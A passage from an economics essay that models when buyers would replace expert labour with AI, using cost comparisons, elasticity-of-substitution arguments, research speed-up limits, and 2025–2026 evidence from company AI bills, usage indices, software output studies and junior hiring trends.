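Suppose that checking takes an hour and costs $120, and that 2% of the AI's jobs still contain a serious mistake after the check, compared with 0.5% of the expert's.

| Cost of a serious mistake | AI's total | Expert's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | $360 | $1,010 |
| $53,000 | $1,220 | $1,225 |
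| $100,000 | $2,160 | $1,460 |

The AI is the better choice if a serious mistake costs less than about $53,000. Free tokens would raise that limit only to $56,000, while halving the AI's mistake rate would raise it to $160,000. On these figures, a firm would use the AI for routine contracts and its lawyers for a merger.

Banerjee and Singh also assume that making an AI more capable raises its cost no faster than greater skill raises a person's pay. Mistakes aside, an AI that undercuts a junior lawyer would then undercut a senior one too. They call the assumption a modelling premise, and some evidence goes against it. Ord estimates that GPT-5 cost about nine times as much per hour of human work on two-hour tasks as on 45-minute ones, while the engineer's rate stayed the same. If costs keep rising like that near each new model's limit, AI will replace people on the easier tasks and leave them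 the hard ones.

Buyers can also automate part of a task. Li and colleagues model a firm that chooses how much AI accuracy to buy. Since the last gains in accuracy cost the most, the firm often automates only part of the task and has people do the rest. They applied the model to 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting products, and estimated that a typical firm would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks. Most of the saving came from partial automation. That share rises sharply if one system serves every firm.

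This result depends on each gain in accuracy costing more than the last. That is realistic for a firm training its own system, but a buyer who waits may get the extra accuracy from the next general-purpose model at no extra charge. The price of reaching a given score has fallen fastest for the high scores that models reached only recently, which suggests that many of the stopping points will move.

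### When everything except thinking is scarce

Most expert work combines thinking with other things, such as experiments, data, meetings and approvals. Economists often describe this kind of combination with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [a × Tʳ + (1 − a) × Oʳ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, T is thinking, O is everything else, and a is the weight on thinking. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, but if σ is above 1, a buyer with plenty of one input can mostly do without the other.

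Let thinking have a weight of 0.6, start with one unit of each input, and make thinking 100 times more plentiful:

- At σ = 0.5, r is −1, so output is 1 / (0.6/100 + 0.4) = about 2.5.
- At σ = 2, r is 0.5, so output is (0.6 × 10 + 0.4)² = about 41.

The last column below shows the share of the budget that would go to thinking if each input earned what it adds to output. The share starts at 60%.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With unlimited thinking | Share of spending on thinking, at 100 times |
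| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 16 | no limit | 60% |
| 2 | 5.3 | 41 | no limit | 94% |

The 2.5 matches the speed-up Amdahl's law gave for a project that is 60% thinking, because Amdahl's law is the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5.

When the elasticity is low, cheap thinking shifts spending towards everything else. An expert who also runs experiments, chooses problems or wins over clients can earn more, even after AI takes over the thinking. When the elasticity is high, nearly all the money goes to thinking, and an expert whose thinking AI has replaced can earn little from other work.

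The weight on thinking also matters. If it were 0.99, as it might be in pure mathematics, 100 times as much thinking would raise output 50-fold even at an elasticity of 0.5.

### The case for weak links

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low. Their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) divides the economy into tasks that a person or a machine can do. Within a task the two are perfect substitutes, and the buyer uses whichever does more per dollar. Substitution between tasks is hard, with an elasticity of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti call the remaining slow tasks "weak links" because they limit total output.

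They then ask how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at the tasks that account for a share s of spending. The answer is

gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would add about 2% to output if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, and less if it were 0.3. If AI became infinitely productive at thinking tasks worth a third of GDP, output would rise by 18% at an elasticity of 0.3, rise by 50% at 0.5, and more than triple at 0.75.

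Jones and Tonetti base their case for 0.3 partly on studies of how easily firms swap machines for workers. A review of many such studies supports an average of 0.3, and two recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits because firms can also change which tasks they automate. This makes machines and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

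A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. We would expect such a fall if the elasticity were below 1. If AI's share of income kept rising for many years as AI got cheaper, that would be evidence against weak links, although even with weak links the share can rise for a while as AI spreads to new tasks.

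They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, no matter how much existing machines improved. So for a buyer of expert work, the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how cheaply it does any one of them.

When Jones and Tonetti run their model forward with automation continuing at its historical pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060. The paper is preliminary, and one of its main inputs is a rough guess. Jones and Tonetti used an AI research tool to estimate the share of tasks that businesses had automated in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement".

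Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, the unautomated tasks that many economists expect to hold growth back. AI researchers expect large effects within decades or even years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones writes that faster growth requires AI to take over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws on Jones's arguments to predict only modest effects in the medium term. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, with growth of 13% by 2040, is too slow, and predicts at least 30% because automation will come sooner.

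These forecasts are for whole economies, and a single buyer's weak links can be quite different. A drug company that gets ten years of thinking for the price of a car still has to pay for clinical trials, while a software company with good tests has far fewer tasks left over.

### How much faster research could go

The economist Benjamin Jones applies similar reasoning to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), where he asks how much progress a dollar buys when AI does some of the tasks. About two thirds of research spending goes to researchers' pay, and the rest goes to equipment, buildings and materials. He mostly uses an elasticity of 0.5.

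If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do and people kept all their current tasks, the whole budget could go to people, which would buy 1.5 times as much of their work. The machines' tasks would also stop holding back the result, adding another factor of 1.5 and making research 2.25 times as fast overall. If AI also took over some of the researchers' tasks, the speed-up would be 1 divided by the square of the share of spending that previously went to the tasks people still do.

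The table gives his formula's upper limits, and the time a project would need for ten years of progress at the same yearly spending.

| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up | Time for ten years of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.25 | 4.4 years |
| 25% | 4 | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 9 | 1.1 years |
| 75% | 36 | 3 months |
| 90% | 225 | 16 days |

To do a decade's research in a couple of weeks, AI must therefore do about 90% of researchers' work almost infinitely well. Jones concludes that if more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer, even millions of cheap, genius-level AIs won't make progress ten times faster. The maximum speedup is lower still if AI can't improve telescopes, materials and laboratory machines. If infinitely good AI does half of the non-human tasks and none of the human ones, progress speeds up by only 44%.

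He expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software, where thinking is nearly all of the work. The table also leaves out the possibility that each discovery is harder to find than the last, which would make progress slower in the later years of a decade than in the first.

The elasticity of 0.5 comes from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They looked at hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found an elasticity below 1 in all of them, with a median of about 0.5. But they measured what happens when the people on a team change, and the elasticity may be different when a machine replaces some of them.

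Benjamin Jones also argues from experience. A computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, a task that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. If AI took over only a quarter of researchers' tasks in some field and research there sped up more than fourfold per dollar, his elasticity would be too low for that field.

He suggests measuring the elasticity directly by giving AI some of the tasks in a research project and seeing how much the whole project improves. PaperBench, a test in which AI tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, already divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best model scored 21%.

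### Ways round the limits

Amodei accepts that other things limit what intelligence can achieve. He lists five:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for earlier results.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however clever they are.
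- **People.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and an AI that behaves well won't break the rules to save time.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He replies that intelligence gets around many of these limits over time. An AI could find a way to learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals, design a better accelerator or help improve the system for clinical trials. In economists' terms, he expects the elasticity to be low at first and rise later.

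His best evidence is that some discoveries came late. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of bacteria's immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. If many discoveries are delayed that long because nobody notices the connection, a large supply of good thinking could speed up biology a great deal. He thinks the rate of such discoveries could rise tenfold or more.

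The difficulty is that people remember the discoveries that could have been made earlier and forget the many ideas that looked just as promising but failed in the laboratory. The next few years should provide a better test. Amodei is right that the limits can loosen if teams that use AI need far fewer experiments per result, but the limits still hold if those teams run the same number and only plan them faster.

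Amodei also assumes that AI will direct nearly all of a biologist's work, by controlling robots or telling people what to do. Much of his disagreement with Benjamin Jones is therefore about how many tasks AI can take over. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, a commenter goes further than Amodei and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of the limits he describes are unavoidable.

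The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on the fourth item in his list. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new AI method can appear quickly but spread slowly, because organisations have to change how they work. They compare AI with electricity, which did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings around it, decades later.

A firm that gets a cheap plan from an AI still has to find out whether the plan works. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), summarising work by the economists Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans, explains that a proposal can look convincing but fail because of bad data or the people who have to carry it out. Firms need pilots, audits and trials to find the good proposals, and these take time and staff.

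The slow-diffusion explanation is hard to disprove in the short run, since employers could also be keeping their experts because AI isn't good enough yet. The explanation would look wrong if many large employers replaced experts within a year or two of AI matching them on the whole job.

### What a person's hour is worth

People can keep working even if AI is better at everything, because the chips that run it are limited. Suppose that in one hour a chip can review ten contracts or handle two negotiations, and a lawyer can review one contract or handle one negotiation. Each negotiation then takes time in which the chip could have reviewed five contracts, or the lawyer one. Economists call these forgone reviews the opportunity cost of the negotiation.

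If the lawyer takes over one negotiation from the chip, the lawyer does one fewer review and the chip does five more. The client gets four extra reviews from the same hours. The lawyer has a comparative advantage in negotiation despite being slower at both jobs.

Comparative advantage means the lawyer still has useful work to do, but it doesn't guarantee a good wage. An hour of the lawyer's negotiating frees half an hour of chip time, so if a chip rents for $3 an hour, the client would pay at most $1.50 for the lawyer's hour. If chips were so scarce that one rented for $300 an hour, the limit would be $150.

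Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds a theory of the whole economy on this idea. He assumes that developers eventually learn how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the first of these. A person's wage then can't exceed

price of compute × compute needed to do that person's work.

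Because the work still takes compute, the wage stays above zero. But it stops rising with the economy, which grows as fast as the stock of compute. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, and the owners of compute receive almost all the rest.

Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which has to grow for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Energy and science are probably bottlenecks, and he suggests that crafts, hospitality and even academic economics may be supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some alongside it. If people did any of it alone, it would limit growth, because the number of people is fixed. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because their pay is too low to justify using compute instead.

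The table uses the chip rents from earlier sections to show where the ceiling would be for an expert's hour. The estimate by caseymilkweed implies half a chip-hour, and the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain is 50 chip-hours.

| H100 chip-hours needed to do an expert's hour of work | Ceiling at $0.83 an hour (cost of owning the chip) | At $3 | At $12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | $0.42 | $1.50 | $6 |
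| 5 | $4 | $15 | $60 |
| 50 | $42 | $150 | $600 |

The ceiling starts to matter when it falls below the expert's current pay. For an expert paid $120 an hour, it is already lower in every case except the two in the bottom row where chips rent for $3 or more. But the table covers only work that AI can do completely, including the checking. For other work, no amount of compute is enough yet, so there is no ceiling.

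Chip rents can help test how much expert work AI can already replace. If five chip-hours could replace an hour of work by an expert paid $120 an hour, each chip-hour would be worth $24 to an employer, eight times the $3 rent. Employers would compete for chips until higher rents or lower expert pay closed the gap. The gap remains, so probably either AI can't yet do most of that work completely, or checking and slow adoption are reducing the savings.

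Replacing experts everywhere also takes far more chips than replacing a few. If the computing power of the world's AI chips keeps growing at its recent rate, it would match that of a billion knowledge workers between about mid-2030 and mid-2035, based on Restrepo's figures for the brain's computing power. The token-based estimates above imply an earlier date.

How pay falls depends on whether the chips or the method for automating the work arrives last. If AI can already do the work but chips are scarce, wages change gradually and people move to other tasks as compute gets cheaper. If chips are plentiful but no one has found a way to automate the last task, experts who do that task can earn a large premium until someone automates it. Their pay then drops at once. So even if a tax adviser's fees rise for years, they could still drop suddenly.

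Restrepo also argues that workers as a group end up no worse off than before AGI. They could set up a zone without AI and earn their old wages there. If the economy is efficient, moving them into that zone can't raise total output, so they must already be earning at least as much outside it. The argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for something scarce, such as land or energy. It also applies only to total pay, so individual professions can still earn less. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

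His central assumption is that enough compute can replace any kind of work, including a therapist's. He thinks an AI with every therapist's skill and unlimited patience would win over most patients who want a human. If patients kept paying high fees for human therapists after seeing that a much cheaper AI got the same results, compute couldn't replace that work, and his ceiling wouldn't apply to it.

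### Whether buyers would want more thinking

If thinking gets cheaper, people may buy more of it, and each purchase may still need some expert time. Economists measure how much purchases respond to price with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in the quantity sold for each 1% fall in price.

If a decade of AI work costs $40,000 in tokens and needs the 830 hours of expert steering used in the earlier arithmetic, the total at $120 an hour is about $140,000, a seventeenth of the $2.4 million an expert would cost. Each decade of work would need 4% as much expert time, so demand would have to rise 24-fold to keep all the experts busy.

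| Elasticity of demand | Decades bought for each one before | Expert hours needed, compared with before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 | 17% |
| 1 | 17 | 71% |
| 1.12 | 24 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 71 | 296% |

Demand for tax returns is probably near the top of the table, because a household needs only one a year, however cheap it is. Demand for software or medical research could be near the bottom, since people want many programs and treatments that nobody can afford to develop now. Even there, demand could take years to respond, because buyers need time to find questions worth asking. Wladawsky-Berger notes in the same summary that genius-level AI may overwhelm demand in the short run.

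We could tell which case applies by counting how much more buyers order when the price of some kind of advice falls sharply. If they order only a little more, the people who provide that advice will lose work.

Some experts will also find it easier than others to move to new questions. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) compares routine workers, who apply existing knowledge, with geniuses, who create new knowledge at a cost that rises with its distance from what people already know. When cheap AI geniuses arrive, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. In the long run, AI may displace routine workers completely if it becomes nearly as efficient as a human genius.

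By this reasoning, the adviser who answers 20,000 standard tax questions is more at risk of displacement than the mathematician with one conjecture. The result depends on AI performing worse relative to people as questions get more unusual. Models' poor record at choosing research directions supports that assumption, but Astra's solutions to open Erdős problems are a reason for caution. If AI came to do better on new questions than on routine ones, the model's prediction of who is displaced would be backwards. In a comment on the paper, Garicano (2025, *The Economics of Superabundant AI*) describes the evidence so far as mixed.

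### When checking is the scarce input

Thinking could become almost free while the time of people who can tell good work from bad stays limited. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu expect the cost of automating work to fall rapidly and the cost of verifying it to fall much more slowly, because verification depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI can produce and what people can afford to check would then keep growing.

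GDPval's figures imply that if every professional stopped doing tasks and only reviewed AI work, they could review 3.7 times as many tasks as they used to complete. At GPT-5's win rate, the tasks that passed would come to about 1.4 times their old output. Buying more AI work wouldn't raise that limit, but a higher pass rate or quicker reviews would.

Experts would then be paid for their judgement, and perhaps for their willingness to take the blame. The same shortage could raise their pay, at least for those already good at spotting mistakes. Catalini and colleagues worry about where the next generation of experts will come from, because people usually learn to judge work by doing a lot of it in junior jobs, which AI may replace first.

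Buyers can ease the shortage by using AI to check AI. Benjamin Jones thinks it may be critical for AI to get better at verifying its own work, because that would extend AI to more research tasks and reduce the need for costly human checks. Computers already do most of the checking for formal proofs, but the AI judge in the Remote Labor Index was too lenient to replace human evaluators.

Firms that buy AI work may also check it less than they should. If a firm sells AI-written advice and its clients bear most of the cost of any mistakes, the firm saves money by skipping review. It would then replace its experts even when doing so raises the total cost, including the clients' losses.

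Insurance prices would give an early sign that the need to check AI's work no longer limits its use. If insurers covered unchecked AI tax advice for about what they charge to cover a human adviser, a firm could stop reviewing the advice and still know what mistakes would cost it.

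## Records from firms and labour markets

Economic models describe when buyers should replace experts with AI. Company bills, usage logs, output counts and hiring data give some idea of whether buyers have started doing so. Much of this evidence comes from firms that sell AI or use far more of it than average, so it matters who published each figure.

### AI bills larger than payroll

In April 2026 Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, told the news site Axios that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Fortune (2026) cited his remark as a sign that AI costs some companies more than their staff do.

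His team is unusual, though, because it helps make Nvidia's foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build products on (Tom's Hardware, *Talent over tokens*, 2026). Much of its compute probably goes on training and experiments, which no employee could do by hand. Goldman (2026) reported in *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* that these teams wanted more chips than they had. Compute that costs more than the staff who use it isn't necessarily an expensive substitute for them, just as a particle accelerator isn't a substitute for physicists. Nvidia also profits when companies buy more compute, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that he would be "alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 of tokens.

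Other companies have run up large bills. Uber used up its yearly AI budget in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month (Landymore 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). Landymore also cites research by the spending platform Ramp, which found that the businesses most enthusiastic about AI spend about $7,500 per employee a month. Apple is lowering its limit from $300 to $200 per employee a day, according to Business Standard's *Enterprises face a reckoning in their AI costs*. GetSwan, with a team of four, spent $113,000 in one month.

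An expert who costs $120 an hour costs about $20,000 a month. Assuming 21 working days a month, the table compares that with these bills and with the usage of OpenAI's median researcher, which was $2,400 a day at list prices.

| Company | AI bill per person per month | Share of the expert's $20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uber, maximum | $1,500 | 8% |
| Apple, maximum under the $200 limit | $4,200 | 21% |
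| Ramp's heaviest users | $7,500 | 38% |
| GetSwan, one month | $28,000 | 141% |
| OpenAI, median researcher | $50,400 | 252% |

Even the last two rows don't show that AI costs more than people for the same work, because a bill depends on usage as well as price. Suppose a researcher on $20,000 a month runs agents that cost $30,000. Each hour of human work the agents replace costs $50 if they replace 600 hours, but $300 if they replace only 100. The agents cost less than an expert at $120 an hour if they replace more than 250 hours plus the time people spend checking their work.

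A large AI bill could even support the claim. In the previous section's formula, thinking takes up 94% of the budget when it becomes 100 times more plentiful and can easily replace other inputs. To find out whether AI is cheaper, a firm would need to know how much finished work it accepted before and after adopting AI, how many hours people spent directing and checking the agents, and how much similar staff achieved without them.

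Some of the 2026 spending also went on work that nobody needed. Amazon ranked employees by the tokens they used, and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Both companies have since dropped their leaderboards. By July, costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity, according to ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026). Microsoft cut its employees' token spending in August.

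Token prices fell in the autumn, which eased the pressure. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* reports Ramp data showing that business spending on AI slowed while token use kept growing. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, mostly credits competition between the leading vendors. He says firms still buy the best models because those have become much cheaper. In *Downward momentum on AI prices could be coming*, an executive at the software company Splunk told Higgins that total AI spending was still rising and that the industry was limited by supply rather than demand.

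The caps are some evidence against the strongest version of the claim. A firm that was sure each dollar of tokens replaced $60 of expert time would have little reason to stop at $1,500 a month. But a cap may still make sense if the firm can't tell useful tokens from wasted ones, even if the useful ones are worth far more than they cost.

Surveys also show modest returns. The software company Cloudera found that 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned AI plans because of token costs, according to ITPro's *AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise* (2026). Only 23% said that AI generated more value than it cost, and 58% said the two were about equal. These are opinions, and respondents may have included setup costs. Cloudera sells software for managing data and AI, so it benefits when executives worry about controlling spending. Still, if AI did expert work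 for a sixtieth of the price, more than a quarter of respondents should have said that it was worth more than it cost.

### What businesses choose to automate

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) studied a million exchanges from August 2025 between Claude and customers who connect it to their own software and pay by the token. In 77% of the exchanges, the customer mostly handed the task over instead of working through it with the model, compared with about half on Anthropic's chat site.

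The customers used Claude more for expensive tasks. Computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks and made up 44% of the exchanges. Across types of occupation, a 1% higher cost went with a 3% higher share of use. Appel and colleagues concluded that the model's abilities and the value of the work mattered more than the price.

Costlier tasks see more use because Claude is good at programming, which takes a lot of tokens, not because higher prices attract buyers. When Appel and colleagues compared similar tasks, a 1% higher cost went with 0.29% less use. By this estimate, which they call preliminary, a 10% price cut would raise use by about 3%.

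That response looks too weak to keep experts busy, since demand had to rise 24-fold in the previous section's example. But tokens are only part of what a task costs. If they make up a tenth of the full cost, including set-up and checking, a 10% cut in token prices lowers the full cost by only 1%, and a 3% rise in use is a strong response. If they make up half, the full cost falls by 5%, and the same rise is weak. Anthropic's logs don't record the other costs, so we can't tell from them which share is closer to the truth.

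The sample also leaves out any task that was too expensive for customers to try, so price could be preventing a lot of work without affecting these results. The data predate the bills that led companies to impose caps in 2026.

Appel and colleagues suspect that information is often the tighter limit. Across tasks, inputs that were 1% longer came with outputs only 0.38% longer, so outputs twice as long came with inputs roughly six times as long. A company can hand over its whole codebase fairly easily. But to write a sales strategy for an important customer, a model may need to know things that account managers have learned over years of working with that customer and never written down.

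Anthropic has since published three more editions of the index:

- In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks had grown from 28% to 32% of business use. Office and administrative work rose to 13%. Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer.
- In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that programming was still moving from chats to automated software. More experienced users tried more valuable tasks and were more likely to succeed.
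- In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) matched work conversations to the occupations that normally do those tasks. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third.

The June comparison is relevant to Banerjee and Singh's assumption that AI's cost rises no faster than people's pay. Marketing managers earn 2.2 times as much as editors, and their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens, so the assumption is close to right for that pair. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but their tasks used one-twentieth as many tokens. The figures cover only Anthropic's chat and Cowork products, not the software connections that businesses use for automation.

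People also stayed more involved in the better-paid work, taking 1.53 times as many turns in each conversation. Anthropic interprets this as AI assisting these workers more than replacing them. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it would like AI to be popular with workers, though it also publishes less favourable results.

### More code than finished software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of an unnamed mid-sized software company that has most of the records needed to work out what AI costs per unit of work. The company set no limit on its developers' token use. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review). The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, so the academic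 team had little reason to make the results look good.

The data cover 802 developers up to April 2026, and the main estimates use the 564 who were active in at least three months. An active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

Output might have grown without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. Their main estimate is that by April 2026 output was 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows over time.

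Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool by then, rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Combining this with the output figures gives a rough price per unit:

- At a gain of 1.46 times, about 14 of the 44 monthly pull requests were extra.
- $856 / 14 = about $61 of tokens for each extra pull request.
- A developer who costs $20,000 a month and submits 30 pull requests without AI costs about $660 for each.

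The tokens therefore cost less than a tenth as much as the developer's time. If the true gain was only 14%, each extra pull request cost about $160, which is still cheap. But these figures leave out code reviewers, whose work grew a lot.

Pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the mandate and 68% by the end, when AI was reviewing 84%. The share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The company didn't have to undo changes more often afterwards, which is reassuring, but code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause trouble.

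The gains were also uneven. Developers submitted 44% more pull requests in projects created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish reliably from zero. An expert's memory of past decisions matters most in old code. He and his colleagues regard the company as a near-best case, since it was keen on AI and had generous budgets and a lot of new code.

Pull requests need further work before they become a product that customers use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they adopted automatic completion, interactive agents and agents that work unattended, relative to output without AI.

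| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

People do more of the work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This implies tighter limits than the values of 0.3 to 0.5 mostly used by Benjamin Jones and by Jones and Tonetti.

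A simplified calculation shows how much the other stages limit releases. It combines coding and everything else in the same formula as before, and assumes that 2.8 times the coding produces 1.3 times the releases. Unlimited coding would then raise releases to only 1.33 times their old level at an elasticity of 0.25, or 1.56 times at 0.5. Either way, most of the possible gain from more coding has already happened, and further gains would have to come from the later stages.

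Demirer and colleagues chose the elasticity to fit the shrinking gains in their data, so it isn't an independent test of the weak-links theory. Developers may also put more into each release or start experimental projects they never meant to publish, which could explain part of the pattern. The data leave out most software that companies write for their own use, which accounts for a lot of paid programming. The team used internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the AI tools, but Microsoft is unlikely to have wanted a result showing a gap between code and releases.

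Demirer and colleagues also checked four stores for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the stores. Either the extra apps are poor or customers need more time to find them. A buyer who got a decade of programming for the price of a car would still lack users for the software.

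Anthropic's own staff show a similar pattern. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, engineers saved 5.1 times as many sets of code changes per person in May 2026 as in December 2025, and legal staff processed 3.1 times as many contracts per person. Salespeople closed only 1.7 times as many deals per person, and recruiters made 1.4 times as many hires. Deals and hires need somebody outside the company to agree, which could explain the smaller gains. Demand for Anthropic's products was also growing quickly, so some of the extra deals probably had nothing to do with agents.

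Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic published these results a month before its stock-market debut, when it had good reason to show investors that its product works, so its admission that human attention limits the agents is more believable.

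### Fewer junior hires

The clearest changes in employment so far are among beginners rather than experts. At Anthropic, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires. About a third of managers of machine-learning staff said they were hiring less because of AI. The company still hired more technical staff in total, and its hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently.

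Other firms describe slower hiring more often than dismissals. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* summarises a second report, for which Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 of the company's American customers. About two thirds of the firms had hired fewer people than they would have without AI. Ten had hired more because of AI, mostly to install and support it. Only two said that someone had lost a job because AI eliminated their role. The economists chose a varied sample rather than a representative one, and managers may be reluctant to tell a supplier about redundancies.

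The company in He and colleagues' study didn't shrink its coding workforce either. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold and pull requests per person rose 2.09-fold, so about 50% more people were submitting code. Some were managers who had written little code before, so the increase wasn't all new hires.

National data cover far more people but are weaker evidence about causes. A study by the Federal Reserve, which doesn't sell AI products, found that employment of coders is growing about 3% a year more slowly than before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after allowing for changes that affected whole industries. If that means three percentage points, there would be about 9% fewer coders after three years than otherwise. The study doesn't control for AI's effects on the wider economy.

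The best-known evidence on young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They found that since late 2022, entry-level workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had done worse than other workers. In an August 2026 update, they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement.

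A 19% gap could appear without any of these workers losing their jobs. If employment grew from 100 to 123 among the peers and stayed at 100 in the exposed group, the gap would be 19%. AI alone also doesn't easily explain the timing. GPT-4's time horizon was only a few minutes, so it is hard to see how AI could have replaced many junior programmers in 2023. Interest rates had risen sharply in 2022, and technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

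Remote work is another possible cause. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, and employers may find beginners harder to train at a distance. They would then prefer experienced staff even if AI didn't exist. Comparing firms could separate the two explanations. If remote work is the cause, the gap should be smaller at firms that brought staff back to the office, however much they spend on AI. If AI is the cause, junior hiring should fall at each firm around the time its AI use rises.

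Joshua Gans, whom Appel and colleagues cite, suggests instead that AI may have made experienced workers more productive and so more sought after, which would widen the gap even if AI replaced no one. If he is right, experienced workers' pay should rise along with their employment.

Either AI or remote work could explain why beginners have lost ground while experts haven't. The AI explanation fits the benchmarks, where agents match newcomers on well-specified work but don't match experienced people at choosing what to work on. Hiring fewer juniors now could lead to the shortage of future experts that Catalini and colleagues worry about.

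Early signs of AI replacing workers may be easier to find among contractors than on payrolls. Nine of the 58 firms in Anthropic's interviews had cut contracted work, such as outsourced programming, customer support and back-office services. Contractors usually deliver defined jobs that clients already have to check, so replacing them with AI adds less checking than replacing employees would. A firm can also stop contracting out work without dismissing anyone, so its own employment figures won't change.
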